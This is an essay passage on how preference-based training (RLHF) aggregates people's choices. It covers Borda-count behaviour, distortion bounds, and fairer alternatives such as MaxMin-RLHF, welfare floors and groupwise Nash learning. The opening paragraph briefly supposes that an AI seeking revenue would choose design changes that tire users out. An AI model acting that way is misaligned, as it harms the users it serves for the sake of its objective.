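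The changes may also all push in the same direction, perhaps because they come from the same design habit, and nobody may know whether they help or harm users. The expected effect is then zero, but everyone ends up a full unit better or worse off, so it would be reckless not to check which. If tiring users out raises revenue, an AI seeking revenue will tend to pick the tiring changes, so we should expect harm.

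Measuring is useful if the result could change the decision. Suppose a change brings outsiders 4,000 units and is equally likely to help or harm users by 10,000. The AI would approve it without measuring, for an expected gain of 4,000. If it measures first, it can reject the change when users would lose, which raises the expected gain to 7,000, so measuring is worth up to 3,000 units. If the benefit to outsiders were 12,000, the AI would approve the change either way, and a full aggregator would have no reason to measure, though someone who wants to limit individual losses might.

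When the direction of an effect is known, the effort of measuring it justifies using a rough estimate, but not treating the effect as zero. For example, a designer who hasn't timed how long a safety warning takes to read still knows that it takes some time.

Designers can also choose which preferences to measure. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, 2026) considers a developer who can ask people about only some of their preferences and has an AI guess the rest. The method picks the questions that seem most likely to improve the training data, giving extra weight to people whose preferences the AI guesses badly. Under the settings of one of the main experiments, the same improvement counts about 2.5 times as much for someone with an accuracy score of 0.7 as for someone with a score of 0.9. Using true answers for 20% of the comparisons closed 75% to 86% of the gap between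 training only on guesses and training only on true answers. The people were simulated, so real users may be harder to predict.

Ding and colleagues also prove that spending the budget to maximize average accuracy can leave one group with a score close to zero, even when the budget could have met every group's needs. So declining to measure a small group because of the expense can be another way of neglecting it.

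### How training on pooled preferences combines people

Nobody designed the usual way of training chatbots on human feedback as a voting rule, but it works like one. It has four steps:

1. People see two responses to the same prompt and choose the one they prefer.
2. The developer pools the choices and leaves out who made them.
3. A *reward model* learns a single score, u, for each response. It assumes that people choose response a over response b with probability e^(u(a)) / (e^(u(a)) + e^(u(b))), and it finds the scores that best predict the pooled choices.
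4. Further training makes the chatbot more likely to give responses with high scores.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that, with unlimited data and a flexible enough model, the scores rank responses by how often each one beats the others on average. This is a voting rule called the *Borda count*.

They illustrate the danger with a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. If 80 of every 100 users each lose 1 unit from reading about it and the other 20 each gain 50, telling everyone produces a net gain of 920 units. But 80% of the votes go against it, so the chatbot learns to leave the grant out.

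This method in effect rounds preferences before adding them. A choice shows which response someone prefers but not by how much, so a preference worth 50 units and one worth 1 unit each count as one vote. According to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), many developers then round again by keeping only the majority's choice in each comparison and treating the rest as noise. A split of 51 to 49 then counts the same as unanimity.

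The result also depends on how many near-copies of a response are among the options. Suppose 60% of people prefer response A to response B, so A wins. Then someone adds a near-copy of B that everyone finds slightly worse than B. A still beats each rival 60% of the time, but B beats A 40% of the time and the copy 100% of the time, for an average of 70%. B now wins because its average is higher, although nobody has changed their mind about A and B. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to responses with many close neighbours, but someone has to decide which responses count as close.

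Real people's choices are less predictable than votes, which helps a little, since people choose more consistently when they care more. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculated how much this helps. They define *distortion* as the best achievable average welfare divided by the average welfare that a method achieves, in the worst case. A number β measures how reliably people's choices follow their preferences. They prove that if each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

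(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)),

which is about 5 when β is 10.

The proof uses a small group of people with a lot at stake and a large group with almost nothing at stake. Take β = 10, and suppose 4.8% of users would gain 1 unit from one response and nothing from any other. Everyone else would gain 0.01 from any response except that one. The small group chooses its response almost every time. The large group chooses against it only 52.5% of the time, because its members hardly care, but it has 20 times as many people. Every comparison between two responses therefore splits 50 to 50, and the data can't be used to tell the small group's response from the rest, even though it does five times as much good on average.

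The distortion of pooled reward training can be about twice this limit when β is large, and it can grow exponentially with β when training has to keep the chatbot close to its original behaviour, as it usually does. An alternative called *Nash learning* looks for a mix of responses that no other mix beats on average, instead of giving responses scores. Its distortion never exceeds the limit, but it can't find the special response in the example.

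Asking each person for at least two comparisons would help. As Halpern and colleagues explain, one comparison per person can't distinguish a population in which nobody cares from one evenly split between strong opposing preferences, so a developer can't identify the largest individual loss from such data. Under fairly mild assumptions, two comparisons per person are enough to reveal what kinds of people there are and how strongly they feel.

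Pooling can also do more damage in AI agents than in chatbots. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* points out that a reward model's bias against a minority can affect one decision after another when the model guides an agent through a long plan.

### Alternatives to one pooled score

Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed learning a range of scores for each response instead of a single number, so that disagreement shows up as a wide range. They tested this on data in which some people had judged responses for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful response higher for 25% of prompts designed to trick a chatbot. One of their models did so for 32% when it used average scores, but for 13% when it used the bottom of each range. Its accuracy in judging helpfulness was 66%, compared with 68% for the ordinary model.

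So the gain came from giving weight to the worst judgements, not just from recording disagreement. Giving them weight could also give a small group with extreme views a veto, and Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

Another approach protects the worst-served group directly. *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) first tested how well a single reward model predicted the preferences of two simulated groups as one group became rarer in the training data.

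| Majority to minority | Accuracy for the majority | Accuracy for the minority |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 67% | 70% |
| 2 to 1 | 73% | 49% |
| 6 to 1 | 72% | 45% |
| 10 to 1 | 72% | 42% |

When the majority outnumbered the minority 2 to 1, the model already did no better than chance for the minority. The proposed remedy sorts people into groups by their choices, learns a reward model for each group, and trains the chatbot to raise the score of whichever group is doing worst. In a test with only 50 prompts, the judge (GPT-4) preferred the new chatbot's answers to the original's 57.5% and 60% of the time for these two groups. Pooled training scored 55% for the majority and 45% for the minority with a 10 to 1 split, and 56% and 52% with equal groups, which is probably the fairest comparison.

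An objective of this kind ignores the sizes of groups and gains. It would take a large benefit from millions of people to give the worst-off group a tiny one, as long as the millions stayed better off. It could also overlook one badly served person inside a group that does well on average.

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* comes closer to the compromise of maximizing a total within limits, since it maximizes total welfare on condition that nobody falls below a chosen floor. Under its assumptions, this is equivalent to maximizing a weighted sum that gives people who would otherwise fall below the floor just enough extra weight to prevent that. Because the weights depend on the available options, they can maintain the floor when no fixed weights would.

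In a test of the method on 2,387 people's preferences about chatbot responses, both pure summing and ordinary pooled training left some people worse off than if the chatbot had chosen between responses at random. Adding a floor kept everyone at or above the chosen level, but higher floors reduced average welfare more. A small number of people accounted for most of this loss. The method requires information about each person's preferences and assumes that a fixed list of features captures them.

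Much of the conflict disappears when different people can get different answers. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends Nash learning so that the welfare guarantee holds for every group on a list, even if the groups overlap. In a test on ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people, the worst-served group had a distortion of 1.08, so the best single mix of coffees for that group would have been only 8% better. Ordinary Nash learning scored 1.28, worse than the 1.12 from serving coffees at random.

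The developer has to list the groups in advance and know who belongs to them, which may mean collecting sensitive information. A group that nobody thought to list gets no guarantee of its own. A group that makes up 1% of users needs about ten times as many comparisons overall as one that makes up 10%. The method also can't help when everyone has to live with the same decision, such as where to send an ambulance.

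These methods are still mostly experimental. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) reports that developers have not yet applied work on social choice and pluralism to widely available models.

### Treating claims fairly

All of these methods require someone to choose the floor, the groups or the weights. Gabriel (2025), writing with Keeling, starts from this problem in *A Matter of Principle?*. They argue that aiming for an AI that follows people's intentions, or one that is helpful, honest and harmless, gives too little guidance when several parties are involved and rests on the wrong kind of justification. They propose that an AI instead follow principles that come from fair processes and could be justified publicly to the people affected.

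This is closer to contractualism than to any kind of summing, and it could explain why a user should accept a limit that someone else set. But it doesn't settle how to add up small losses. A fair process could lead to full aggregation, limited aggregation or a floor, and people who disagree about those would probably disagree about which process is fair. *Position* (2026) would decide part of this beforehand by putting a floor of non-negotiable aims ahead of pluralism. It accepts that this would rule out many preferences people actually have.

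*The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims* draws on John Broome's view that fairness requires respecting claims in proportion to their strength, and argues for some randomness in algorithmic decisions. If two people need the same indivisible resource and one has a claim three times as strong as the other's, a lottery could give them chances of 75% and 25%, so that the weaker claim counts for something even if that person loses. A system that always chose the stronger claim would do more good in each decision, but over millions of decisions it might turn the same people away every time.
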